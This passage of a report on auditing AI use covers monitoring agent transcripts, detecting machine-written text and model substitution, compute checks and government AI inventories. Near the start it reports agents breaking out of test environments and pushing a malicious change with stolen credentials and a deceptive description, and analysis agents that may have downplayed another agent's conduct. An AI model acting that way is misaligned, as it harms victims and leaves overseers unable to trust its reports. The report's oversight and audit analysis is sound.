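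The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it said the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

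The investigators also had reason to be cautious about GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They noticed no case in which it lied in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed one. An auditor could reduce this risk by using another developer's model, and could measure the other risks by planting violations.

METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. Mother Jones reported that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, admitted to lacking good ways to oversee many agents that work together. Reviewers who read one flagged transcript at a time would have particular trouble with such a case, because the agents divided the work and each transcript shows only one agent's part.

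### From a flag to a decision

A reviewer who recognises a violation still has to get somebody to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical report, says that a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June, but that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Agents got into Hugging Face's servers two weeks later, on 11 July.

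Events moved much faster once the agents had found each other. The first message on the main board dates from the evening of 8 July. By the afternoon of 11 July, a Saturday, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. A team that reviewed its flags weekly could easily have reached the relevant ones after the damage was done.

OpenAI has also described a case in which staff did act. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole trajectories and then restored limited access. This is OpenAI's own account of failures it noticed, so it can't show how often a reviewer's concern leads to no action.

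An auditor can check this with fairly little work, because reviewers at the invented company read only 500 flags a month. The auditor can reread all of them, including those a reviewer dismissed. If the company also requires a written reason for each dismissal and sets a deadline for telling the safety officer about any flag on an unguarded model, the auditor can see whether the report of a violation stopped at the reviewer or at the officer.

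GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. If reviewers at the invented company recognise 70% of the attacks they see, as in the first section, and escalate all of those, the company would report that 4.5% of synthetic attacks reach review and that reviewers escalate 70% of these. A reader could then work out that about 3% of attacks reach a manager.

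An average time to detection is informative only if a company also reports how many attacks it never detected. If the invented company's reviewers read their 500 flags within an hour and never opened the other 9,500, the company could truthfully report an average delay of under an hour.

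## Detecting undisclosed model use from outside

Unlike a company's own reviewers, who can read its logs and flags, journalists, customers and readers usually have only the outputs, meaning published text or answers from a paid service. They can examine text for signs that a model wrote it and test whether a service runs the model it advertises. Both tests are much more reliable with many outputs than with one.

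### Judging one document

If the client from the first section suspects that a model wrote the contractor's report, the client could run it through a detector, a program that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written. Suppose the detector catches 90% of machine-written reports and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Among 10,000 reports, of which a model wrote 100, it would flag 90 correctly and 99 wrongly, so fewer than half of its flags would be right. If a model had written 2,000 of the reports, 96% of the flags would be right. A client with one flagged report doesn't know how common machine-written reports are, and so can't tell how likely the flag is to be right.

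The best commercial detectors wrongly flag less than 1% of texts written entirely by humans. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detector called Pangram flagged five of 5,029 newspaper opinion pieces published before ChatGPT existed, or 0.1%. At that rate, about 90% of the flags in the first example would be correct. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 machine-written ones. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5% after 200 texts with no errors.

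Detectors have more trouble with text that a person and a model wrote together. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a test on abstracts of papers from 2013 to 2015, which no chatbot could have written. Pangram flagged none of the originals, but after a model lightly edited the wording, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero flagged 38%. The detectors caught fewer than 4% of model-rewritten abstracts that had been run through a "humanizer", a tool that disguises machine-written text. An author who uses a model to polish a draft within the rules is therefore more likely to be flagged than one who uses a humanizer to deceive.

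Detectors are also poor at measuring how much a model contributed. *PeerReveal* (2026) took peer reviews that a model had reworded and replaced some of the claims in each with claims that a model had come up with. Its detector labelled 18% of the reviews as AI-generated when a quarter of the claims came from the model, 48% when three quarters did, and 94% when all of them did.

An investigator can catch more text that mixes human and AI writing by counting weaker signals, but this also produces more wrong flags. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's rate of wrong flags rose tenfold when the researchers accepted "mixed" labels and lower confidence. The risk to each applicant is higher still because applicants submit several essays. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays, and errors are independent, about 5% of honest applicants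 with five essays will have at least one flagged.

### Estimating the share in a large collection

An investigator who wants to know only how common machine-written text is can correct for a detector's errors. If α is the share of machine-written texts, the share that the detector flags is α × (its catch rate) + (1 − α) × (its wrong-flag rate). Solving for α gives:

α = (share flagged − wrong-flag rate) / (catch rate − wrong-flag rate)

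In the first example the detector flagged 189 of 10,000 reports, so α = (0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.01, which is the true share. The estimate is right although most of the flags are wrong, because the wrong flags occur at a known rate. It doesn't identify which 100 reports a model wrote, and it depends heavily on the wrong-flag rate when α is small. If that rate were really 1.5%, the same 189 flags would give an estimate of only 0.4%.

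Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, apply the same idea to words, without classifying any document. Their subject was peer review, in which scientists assess each other's papers before publication. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They collected reviews from before ChatGPT, and had a model write reviews of the same papers from the same instructions.
2. For each adjective, they counted how often it appeared in a human sentence and in a machine-written one. "Meticulous" and "commendable", for example, are much more common in the second group.
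3. From these counts they calculated P(x), the probability of a sentence x if a person wrote it, and Q(x), its probability if a model did.
4. They searched for the α that makes the sentences in the new reviews most probable, if each has probability (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x).

Liang and colleagues' estimates of the share of AI text were off by less than 2.4 percentage points on test collections where the share was known. They estimated that a model had substantially modified 10.6% of sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference, up from 1.6% the year before. They found no significant rise in reviews for the Nature family of journals.

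The weak point is Q, the frequency of a word in model-assisted text, because nobody knows which models and instructions people used. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) cites two earlier studies that estimated the model-assisted share of the same computer-science abstracts at 35% and 18%. Its own method avoids the problem by assuming that every model-assisted abstract contained the chosen word, which gives the lowest possible share. By the trend from earlier years, 33% of biomedical abstracts should have contained the word "these" in December 2025, but 50% did. The model-assisted share was therefore at least (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 25%.

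Combining many such words raises that minimum. For full papers in December 2025 it reached 89%, which Holzwarth and colleagues treat as an estimate of the true share. That figure includes papers in which a model edited only one paragraph, and it depends on the assumption that people's own vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend. The estimate would be too high if people picked up chatbots' habits in their own writing, and too low if they avoided telltale words.

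Writing styles also differ between fields and countries. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (Wu and Yao, 2026) applied the mixture method to papers from 2021, when the true figure was roughly zero. The average estimate was 4.4%, but it was 17% in economics and management and about 9% for authors in the United States. Estimating P and Q separately for each field and country removed most of these differences, though the average stayed at 4% to 5%. This check needs only old texts, so an investigator should run it before comparing groups.

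### Newspapers, papers and peer reviews

Three studies compared signs of AI use with what authors disclosed. Russell and colleagues took articles from 1,528 American newspapers and checked 200 of the flagged ones by hand for any mention of AI. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, examined manuscripts submitted to ten cancer journals. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes a report in *Nature* that gives those journals' disclosure rate. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, used the mixture method on journal abstracts and searched full papers for disclosures.

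| Texts | Sample | Method | Check on errors | Share with signs of AI | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 186,507 | Pangram | 5 of 5,029 older opinion pieces flagged | 9.1% | 7 of 200 flagged articles |
| Abstracts submitted to cancer journals, 2024 | 11,959 | Pangram | 40 of 18,467 older abstracts flagged | 23% | Under 25% of authors |
| Journal papers since 2023 | 75,172 full texts | Word mixture | Agreement with three other methods | About 17% in early 2025 | 76 papers |

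The 17% is an inference from He and Bu's ratio of about 40 papers with signs of AI for each one that disclosed it, when 0.43% of papers did so. If a quarter of the papers with signs of AI were false positives, in line with what Wu and Yao found, the ratio would still be 30 to one.

Pangram Labs, which sells the detector, employs some of the newspaper study's authors. The study compared Pangram's labels with GPTZero's on 1,000 articles, and they matched on 98% of the articles Pangram labeled human but only 78% of those it labeled AI-generated. The 9.1% figure may therefore be somewhat high or low, depending on how mixed articles are counted, but GPTZero's labels give no sign that the pattern is an artifact of Pangram's detector.

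A missing disclosure is not necessarily a violation. More than 90% of the 200 newspapers had no public policy on AI, so there was probably no rule to break. Most journals in He and Bu's sample required disclosure, but a few collected it in cover letters or submission forms, which readers never see. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 computer-science conferences, but none of the scientific societies behind those policies specifies what a disclosure should contain. As with New York's hiring law, outsiders can count missing notices more easily than violations. Violations are clearest at the cancer journals, because they required every author to disclose.

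Those journals also banned reviewers from using AI in late 2023. Flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34 and then began rising again. Evanko and Di Natale describe this as a drop of more than 50%, but by their own counts it was 26%.

Detectors disagree most about recent peer reviews. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares two detectors on reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. One, EditLens from Pangram Labs, classified 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, and the other classified 5%. They differed mostly on reviews that a person wrote and a model reworked. Nobody knows the true figure, so an editor would have difficulty choosing a penalty based on either number.

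### Which model is answering

Many customers use a model through an API, which lets their software send requests and receive answers. They pay for a named model, but the provider could answer with a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution. It is an undisclosed use because customers are entitled to know which model they have bought.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the API's answers with those of a reference copy, which an auditor can run if the model's weights are public. The auditor sends the same 25 prompts to both, ten times each. To compare two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they contain the same token. The test then combines three averages:

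distance = similarity within reference answers + similarity within API answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

If answers share 12 tokens on average both within each group and between the groups, the distance is 0. If answers from different groups share only 9, the distance is 6. To check whether such a gap could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

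With these 250 answers from each side, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for subtle changes such as quantization, which means storing a model's weights less precisely to save money. It detected replacement of the whole model more easily, catching every swap except those between two Llama models (Meta's family of open models), where it caught about 75% of the reported pairs.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each, and flagged 11 as different from Meta's release. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would wrongly flag one or two of 31, so most of the 11 probably did differ. The differences could come from quantization, a watermark or a faulty setting, which the test can't distinguish from fraud.

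An alternative needs only one API answer per prompt. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the auditor has the reference copy answer the same prompt about 100 times and finds where the API's answer ranks among those answers. If the provider is honest, every rank is equally likely. If the ranks cluster, another model is probably answering.

Neither test works well when a provider replaces only some answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tested adapted versions of both methods on a provider that swapped 10% of answers, and neither ever caught it with 200 requests. One reason is that honest providers also change a model's settings, such as its temperature, which controls how random its answers are. The researchers set each test's threshold high enough to tolerate such changes, which made the two older methods miss the swapped answers.

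One method distinguishes model substitution, which changes a few answers a lot, from a change in sampling settings, which shifts every answer slightly. The auditor uses a reference copy of the model to score how unlikely each answer is, adjusts for the temperature that best fits the whole batch, and counts the answers that are still extremely unlikely. With 200 requests, costing under 16 cents, the method detected substitution on 10% of requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test setups. On 26 services that made no substitutions, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. In one of the other three setups, the substitute was the previous version of the same model, and the method never detected substitution on 10% of requests and detected it on 25% of requests only 7% of the time.

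Fingerprinting aims to identify which model is answering by sending prompts that draw characteristic replies from different models. It can work without a reference copy, using only earlier replies from each candidate. According to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), earlier researchers found that fingerprints fail to detect quantized copies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports an audit of three "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to offer models such as GPT-5. Some of their services had fingerprints consistent with false claims about which model was answering.

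An auditor also has to distinguish a different model from the same model run with different settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that flagged 78% of full substitutions and 8% of small temperature changes. The audit also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model had switched between its lowest and highest reasoning effort, so a customer who relied on it could accuse an honest provider of substitution.

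When a model's weights are secret, an auditor's only reference is the maker's own service. The auditor can compare a reseller's answers with the maker's, or this month's answers with last month's, but can't show that the maker served the advertised model in the first place. Providers can also recognise an audit. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* lists "benchmark evasion" among its attack scenarios, in which a provider could send known test prompts to the real model and everything else to the cheap one. Many of the prompts in *API-TAIL* come from real conversations, so they are harder to tell apart from ordinary traffic.

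### Watermarks and provenance labels

The maker of a model can make detection easier by putting a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into its text. Liang and colleagues describe a common design. For each new word, a secret rule uses the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and the model slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the rule can detect it by counting the green words.

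Suppose half of all words are green by chance and the watermark raises this to 70%. A text of 200 words would contain about 140 green words instead of 100. The chance that a person would write that many by accident is less than one in 10 million, so such a count is far stronger evidence than a detector's score.

Editing quickly weakens the watermark. If someone rewrote the second half of the text, the count of listed words would fall to about 120, which roughly 30 in 10,000 human texts would reach by chance. If the lists depend only on the previous word, replacing every second word would erase the watermark, because each surviving word would follow a new one. A watermark that uses a single fixed list for the whole text survives such edits better, but an outsider can more easily work out the list by counting words.

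The model's maker has to add the watermark and either share the rule or run the check itself. Anyone who wants to hide a use can choose a model without a watermark, so a missing watermark doesn't show that no model was used. Watermarks can also cause false alarms in the audits described above. Gao and colleagues' test detects a watermark as a change in the model's output, so it may flag an honest provider that adds one.

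Provenance labels are records attached to a file that identify the tool that made it, often with a digital signature so that alterations can be detected. They help a reader who receives the original file, but copying the text into a new document or taking a screenshot of an image produces a copy without the label. Doing either takes no technical skill and may not be deliberate.

### Complaints, records requests and the Reddit experiment

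People who receive a model's output sometimes recognise it and complain. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes a search of all 159,775 author comments at ICLR 2026, which found 58 accusations that a review was AI-generated. Pangram had flagged 50 of the 58 reviews as fully AI-generated, so the accusers were probably right most of the time.

But complaints covered only a small share of cases. The conference had 19,490 submissions. Even if each had received only one review, the lower estimate of 5% would mean about 970 AI-generated reviews, and the complaints would cover 6% of them. Most papers get several reviews, so the actual share is lower.

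The best-known covert use took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. University of Zurich researchers used a model to write comments there to test whether it could change people's minds. They reviewed the comments before posting them from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025, according to *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025). The Decoder counts 1,783 comments and reports that users did not notice. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor among the identities the bots invented.

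The Reddit forum bans undisclosed AI-generated comments. Its moderators learned of the experiment only because the researchers told them afterwards, as a step in their study plan. The moderators then told the users. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study, but that the lead researcher received a warning.

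The mixture estimate would almost certainly have missed the bots. Its error is nearly two percentage points, so 1,783 comments would stand out only if the forum had fewer than about 100,000 comments in those four months, and a forum this popular probably had many more. Model Equality Testing would not have applied, because it needs many answers to the same prompt and each bot wrote a single reply to a different post. A watermark would have helped only if the model's maker had added one and let the moderators check for it.

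A detector could have worked if the moderators had grouped its results by account. If there were 36 accounts, they averaged about 50 comments each. The detector in the first example would flag about 45 of a bot's 50 comments, and an average of 0.5 comments from a human account that posted 50. The real gap would be smaller because short comments are harder to judge than articles, but an account with dozens of flags would still stand out. The moderators would have needed a reason to run the check, and the result would not have shown who controlled the accounts.

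A records request might have answered that question. Many countries let people demand documents from public bodies, and these documents can include a public university's approvals for research on people. But the requester has to know which body to ask and roughly what to ask for, and nothing pointed to Zurich before the researchers came forward. Such laws seldom apply to private companies, so they would not help the contractor's client.

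### Outputs that nobody publishes

Outsiders cannot read all the manuscripts submitted to journals. Evanko and Di Natale could scan rejected manuscripts because they work for the publisher of the journals they studied, the American Association for Cancer Research. They found that the journals were substantially more likely to reject a manuscript before peer review if it contained AI-generated text. Someone who scanned only the published papers would therefore underestimate how many authors had used AI.

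Many other uses leave outsiders nothing to scan. A recruiter may look at a model's score for each applicant and send the same rejection letter as before. A developer may use an unreleased model on its own research for months while customers see only a later product. At the invented company, an unapproved run of the unguarded model returns its output only to the customer.

No method in this section can detect uses like these, however good the detector is. Finding them requires internal logs, bills and compute records, or an employee who reports what happened.

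## Checking declared uses against independent records

A model that nobody outside a company sees still uses computing time, and somebody has to pay for it, log in to it and send it data. The people who keep records of these things often had no part in writing the company's list of uses. A completeness test starts from one of these records and looks for matching entries on the list, as with the unbooked sales in the first section.

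### How the test works

Take the earlier case in which engineers gave five unapproved runs a false version label, so that the invented company's list shows only 195 of the 200 runs on the unguarded model. Suppose the company encrypts the model's weights, and a server under the security team's control releases a key whenever somebody loads them. The auditor could proceed like this:

1. Agree with the company what counts as a use, for which period and in which unit (here, one run on the unguarded model in one month).
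2. Choose a record that every use has to pass through and that the list's author can't edit, such as the log of key releases.
3. Check that this record is itself complete. If the server numbers its releases, a missing number means that somebody deleted an entry.
4. Look for each key release on the list of runs.
5. Ask the company to explain every release without a match, and check each explanation against another document.
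6. Report the total number of releases and how many remain unexplained.

If staff load the model for every run, the log has 200 key releases and the list has 195 runs, so the auditor finds all five hidden runs without reading any output. The false labels make no difference, because the engineers couldn't get the key without leaving an entry. But if staff load the model once a week and keep it running, the log has only four or five releases, and each matches a listed run. Engineers who had copied the decrypted weights to another machine could also run the model there without leaving an entry.

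The auditor would then need a different record. Each of the usual ones has its own gaps.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | Rented chips or subscriptions that nobody declared | Free accounts, the company's own chips, models inside other software |
| Access credentials | People and programs that are able to use a model | Shared accounts, copied weights |
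| Network traffic | Requests to an outside model provider | Models that run on the company's own machines |
| Computing time | Large jobs without a declared purpose | Small jobs, and work hidden inside a declared job |

A record's independence depends on who keeps it. The key log is weak evidence if the head of security keeps it and reports to whoever compiled the list of declared uses. A cloud provider's invoice is better evidence, because to falsify it the company would also have to get the provider to change its copy, and the bank would still have a record of the payment.

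A client who suspects that a model wrote a contractor's report could ask for the contractor's bills and network logs, if the contract allows it. These records might include a chatbot subscription, though that wouldn't show that anyone used it for the report. They would show nothing if an employee had used a free account on a personal phone.

### A gap of 3% in a large cluster

Computing time is the hardest of these records to avoid, since no model runs without it. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month (100,000 × 24 × 30). Suppose the company's declared jobs explain 97% of them. The other 3% is 2.16 million chip-hours, the equivalent of 3,000 chips running all month. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second at its peak, the gap could contain at most:

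2,160,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 8 × 10^24 operations

OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train its 2020 model GPT-3, so the gap is large enough for about 25 such training runs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a 3% gap could add up to that many operations in about 39 days.

The gap could also hide a lot of internal deployment. If an AI agent needed one chip for one hour per coding task, an undeclared model could finish 2.16 million tasks in the month. At that rate, the five unapproved runs would use one part in 14 million of the cluster's time, so this test could never find them.

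Chips never sustain their peak performance in practice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts utilisation, the share of its peak that a chip achieves, between below 1% and around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. For training, about 50% is common. At 50% utilisation, the gap could hold 4 × 10^24 operations, and at 1% it could hold fewer than 10^23.

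Utilisation is a bigger problem because it could hide undeclared work within the 97% of chip time that the company did explain. Suppose the company's records show the declared jobs running at 30% utilisation, but its engineers could do the same work at 50%. The jobs would then need only 41.9 million of the 69.8 million declared chip-hours. The company could use the other 27.9 million, about 13 times the visible gap, for something else, and its records would still show 97% of the time as explained. At 50% utilisation, those hours would yield about 5 × 10^25 operations.

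An auditor can guard against this by assuming that every job ran efficiently and counting only the hours an efficient job would need. But a company that really did run its jobs at 30% could then account for only 58% of its chip-hours, and would appear to be cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor could help such a company improve its efficiency, perhaps with compensation.

They also describe two ways to measure the work more directly. One estimates the number of operations from the chips' power draw, and the other compares power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. Neither method is ready, and small effects can hide a small discrepancy. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, for example, training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

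### Six ways to check another country's AI

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, consider a harder case than a company audit, in which rival states sign an agreement on AI and each suspects the other of cheating. Their working paper, which has not yet been formally peer reviewed, draws on published research and 18 expert interviews. Much of the technology it describes doesn't exist yet.

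The checks cover "large-scale" work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. For such work, an inspector has to establish four things:

- The state ran the jobs it declared.
- Those jobs complied with the agreement.
- The data centres that the inspector knows about did no other large-scale work.
- The state has no hidden clusters.

A violation can occur without any hidden work. In one of the paper's examples, a state openly declares a deployment and hopes nobody will notice that it lacked a required approval. The invented company has the same problem on a smaller scale.

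A state that wants to cheat will pick whichever of the four is hardest to check. If the chances of detection were 90%, 90%, 80% and 10%, the chance of catching a careful cheat would be about 10%, and improving the first three wouldn't raise it.

The paper's six "layers" are separate sets of methods, each of which could in principle establish all four points.

| Layer | Prohibited work in a known data centre | Hidden clusters | Main weakness |
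|---|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Chips sign a record of each job | Chips that refuse unlicensed work would be useless there | Researchers have often broken such features |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared job | Needs tracking of chips from the factory | The strongest version requires redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Large undeclared jobs, with other tests for declared ones | Needs tracking of chips from the factory | Small jobs fall within the margin of error |
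| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know about | Builders, suppliers or staff may report them | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers | Inconsistent answers | People may lie well |
| National intelligence services | Intercepted messages, informants | The same | Other countries can't easily verify the findings |

The taps and sensors can't find a hidden cluster, because somebody has to install them in a building the inspector already knows about. In those two layers, the inspector would follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, which is hard to do for chips already in use.

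Power meters are too coarse to check compliance with many rules. A cluster's overall pattern of power draw may show whether it is training a model or running one, but not whether it is running the model for a prohibited purpose. Satellite images can help find a large data centre, but they are likely to miss one that is underground or underwater, or work that a state has spread over many small sites.

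Only the chip features and the network taps might reveal small-scale deployment, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even a small deployment may be dangerous. These two tools are also among the hardest to build. The taps can read the traffic only if the operator leaves it unencrypted or shares the key, which may weaken the data centre's own security. If the chips' security features proved faulty, states might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million would cost $120 billion.

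An auditor of a single company can start with a much simpler check, since the industry already bills by the chip-hour. A regulator could ask the cloud provider for the company's total chip-hours and compare that with the company's own list of jobs. This would not catch a company that padded its listed jobs to cover hidden ones, but it would expose one that left out a large training run.

### What US agencies leave off their lists

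Governments have more experience declaring AI uses than verifying those declarations. A December 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has since checked several of these inventories.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, whose internal inventory listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025. GAO looked for missing uses by reading documents and interviewing the responsible officials. It found several contractor-supplied tools that the IRS's criminal investigators use to gather online information for their cases. An earlier GAO review had found that the inventory omitted ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities partly with biometric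 technology. IRS officials said they hadn't known that ID.me was using AI.

Much of the underreporting seems to have come from misunderstanding. Officials knew that the IRS had rules for AI but thought they didn't apply to contractors' tools. The criminal investigators blamed unclear instructions from the White House budget office, but also said they might have left tools out to avoid revealing information to people outside law enforcement. A completeness test works the same way whether an omission is mistaken or deliberate, but an official who wants to conceal a tool can also keep it out of the documents that GAO reads.

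The investigators planned to add seven uses. If those were the only ones missing, the inventory was 95% complete, but nobody could know whether they were, because as of May 2025 the IRS had not searched its existing contracts for AI. One purchasing official said there were thousands of documents to examine. Colleagues worried that keyword searches would miss contracts that describe a result without mentioning the technology, as could easily have happened with ID.me. The agency already had AI software that could search the full text of its contracts, and had listed it in its AI inventory.

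Some uses also entered the inventory late. Forty-three that began before August 2022 did not appear in it until 2023 or later. In November 2022, the IRS started work on a tool to spot possible insider threats, but it did not list the tool until June 2025. An auditor who sampled from the inventory between those dates could not have selected it.

GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as one use. The IRS had built a model to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to choose returns to audit for suspected noncompliance. The IRS counted this as one use because the goal was similar. GAO wanted separate entries because the risks might differ. Until they agree on a definition, the number of missing uses depends on which one is applied.

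Other agencies have had similar trouble. In its review of inventories for fiscal 2022, GAO found that five agencies had given comprehensive information on every use, while 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. MeriTalk reported that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024. Its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*, officials had believed between 2021 and 2023 that the agency had nothing to report. As with New York's hiring law, an outsider could not have known whether the lack of a report reflected that belief or a violation.

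Under the current rules, which the budget office revised in April 2025, agencies still have to publish an inventory every year, but they may leave out some common commercial products, uses they consider sensitive, and certain research. Of the IRS's 126 uses, 65 were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, so the public could have seen at most 61.

Newer purchasing rules direct agencies to require vendors to disclose their use of AI "when appropriate". This should help with cases like ID.me, though the disclosure is the vendor's own statement, and an agency that doesn't suspect AI may not ask for it. The IRS agreed to all of GAO's recommendations, and its February 2026 policy specifies when its rules cover contractors' tools.

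### When the customer controls the logs

A developer that installs its model on a customer's own system may have no record of the model's use. Anthropic was in this position with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) during their early 2026 dispute over how the department could use Claude, Anthropic's model.

Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named these two uses in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), dated 26 February, and wrote that the company's contracts with the department had never included either. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic enforced the limits through contract terms and safeguards built into the models.

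The department wanted permission for "all lawful purposes". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the department gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to drop its objections. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either use, but that Anthropic's refusal could jeopardise critical operations and put troops at risk. Amodei wrote that officials had threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label previously reserved for US adversaries, and to use emergency powers to force the removal of the safeguards.

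Even if the department had no interest in the two uses, it had a reason to oppose a ban. Somebody has to decide whether an operation counts as mass surveillance, and the department did not want a supplier to decide that during a military operation. Anthropic's main reply was that limiting use to what is "lawful" permits too much. Amodei gave the example of detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing, which the government can buy without a warrant and which a powerful model could combine into a picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he argued that current models are not reliable enough. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic also said that the department's revised contract language made "virtually no progress" on either point.

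Anthropic could not have verified compliance with its own limits. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company said in an April court filing that it had no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" for them once the Pentagon had deployed them. According to AIChief, Anthropic executive Ramasamy stated in a declaration that a third-party contractor runs Claude on an "air-gapped" system, which has no connection to outside networks, and that Anthropic has no access to it after installation.

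Anthropic had a legal reason to stress that it couldn't reach its model. Newsday reported that the filing was meant to rebut the government's claim that the company was a supply chain risk, and a company can't sabotage an operation through a model it can't reach. But the same lack of access kept Anthropic from auditing how the model was used. Amodei wrote that "to our knowledge" the two exceptions had not been a barrier to the armed forces' use of Claude, but Anthropic could know only what the customer chose to tell it or what users complained about. The built-in safeguards would still block some requests, but nobody at Anthropic would see how often, or whether users had found a way around them.

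### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes excerpts from it and claims it has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". The table compares the two arrangements as each company describes them.

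| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the company wants to prevent | Mass domestic surveillance, fully autonomous weapons | The same two, and high-stakes automated decisions |
| Permission for all lawful purposes | Refused | Granted, with stated limits |
| Where the model runs | Air-gapped system run by a contractor | Cloud only |
| What the company can see | Nothing after deployment | Use that its own classifiers check |
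| Staff | No access after deployment | Engineers with security clearance, and safety researchers "in the loop" |

The cloud arrangement makes OpenAI's limits easier for an auditor to check than Anthropic's were, at least in principle. OpenAI says it runs the safety software itself and can update the classifiers that check for prohibited uses, so it has a record that the customer did not write.

The published terms are narrower than OpenAI's stated aims, however. The company lists "no use" of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract forbids the model from independently directing them only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the department writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published excerpts cite a weapons directive by its date, 25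 January 2023, but include no general statement that the other rules apply only in their current form. The full contract may include one.

The first version of the surveillance clause banned "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. On 2 March, OpenAI added language that covers bought data, which addresses Amodei's example. The company also said the department had affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement. The added clause bans only intentional surveillance. A classifier can detect that an analyst has asked the model to sort a file of phone locations, but it can't detect the analyst's reason for asking, whether the analyst knows that the file includes Americans, or what the analyst does with the answer.

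OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which the cloud-only terms exclude. That is probably true of a weapon that has to work without a connection, but it is less clear for one that stays linked to a data centre, where a cloud model could in principle choose the targets.

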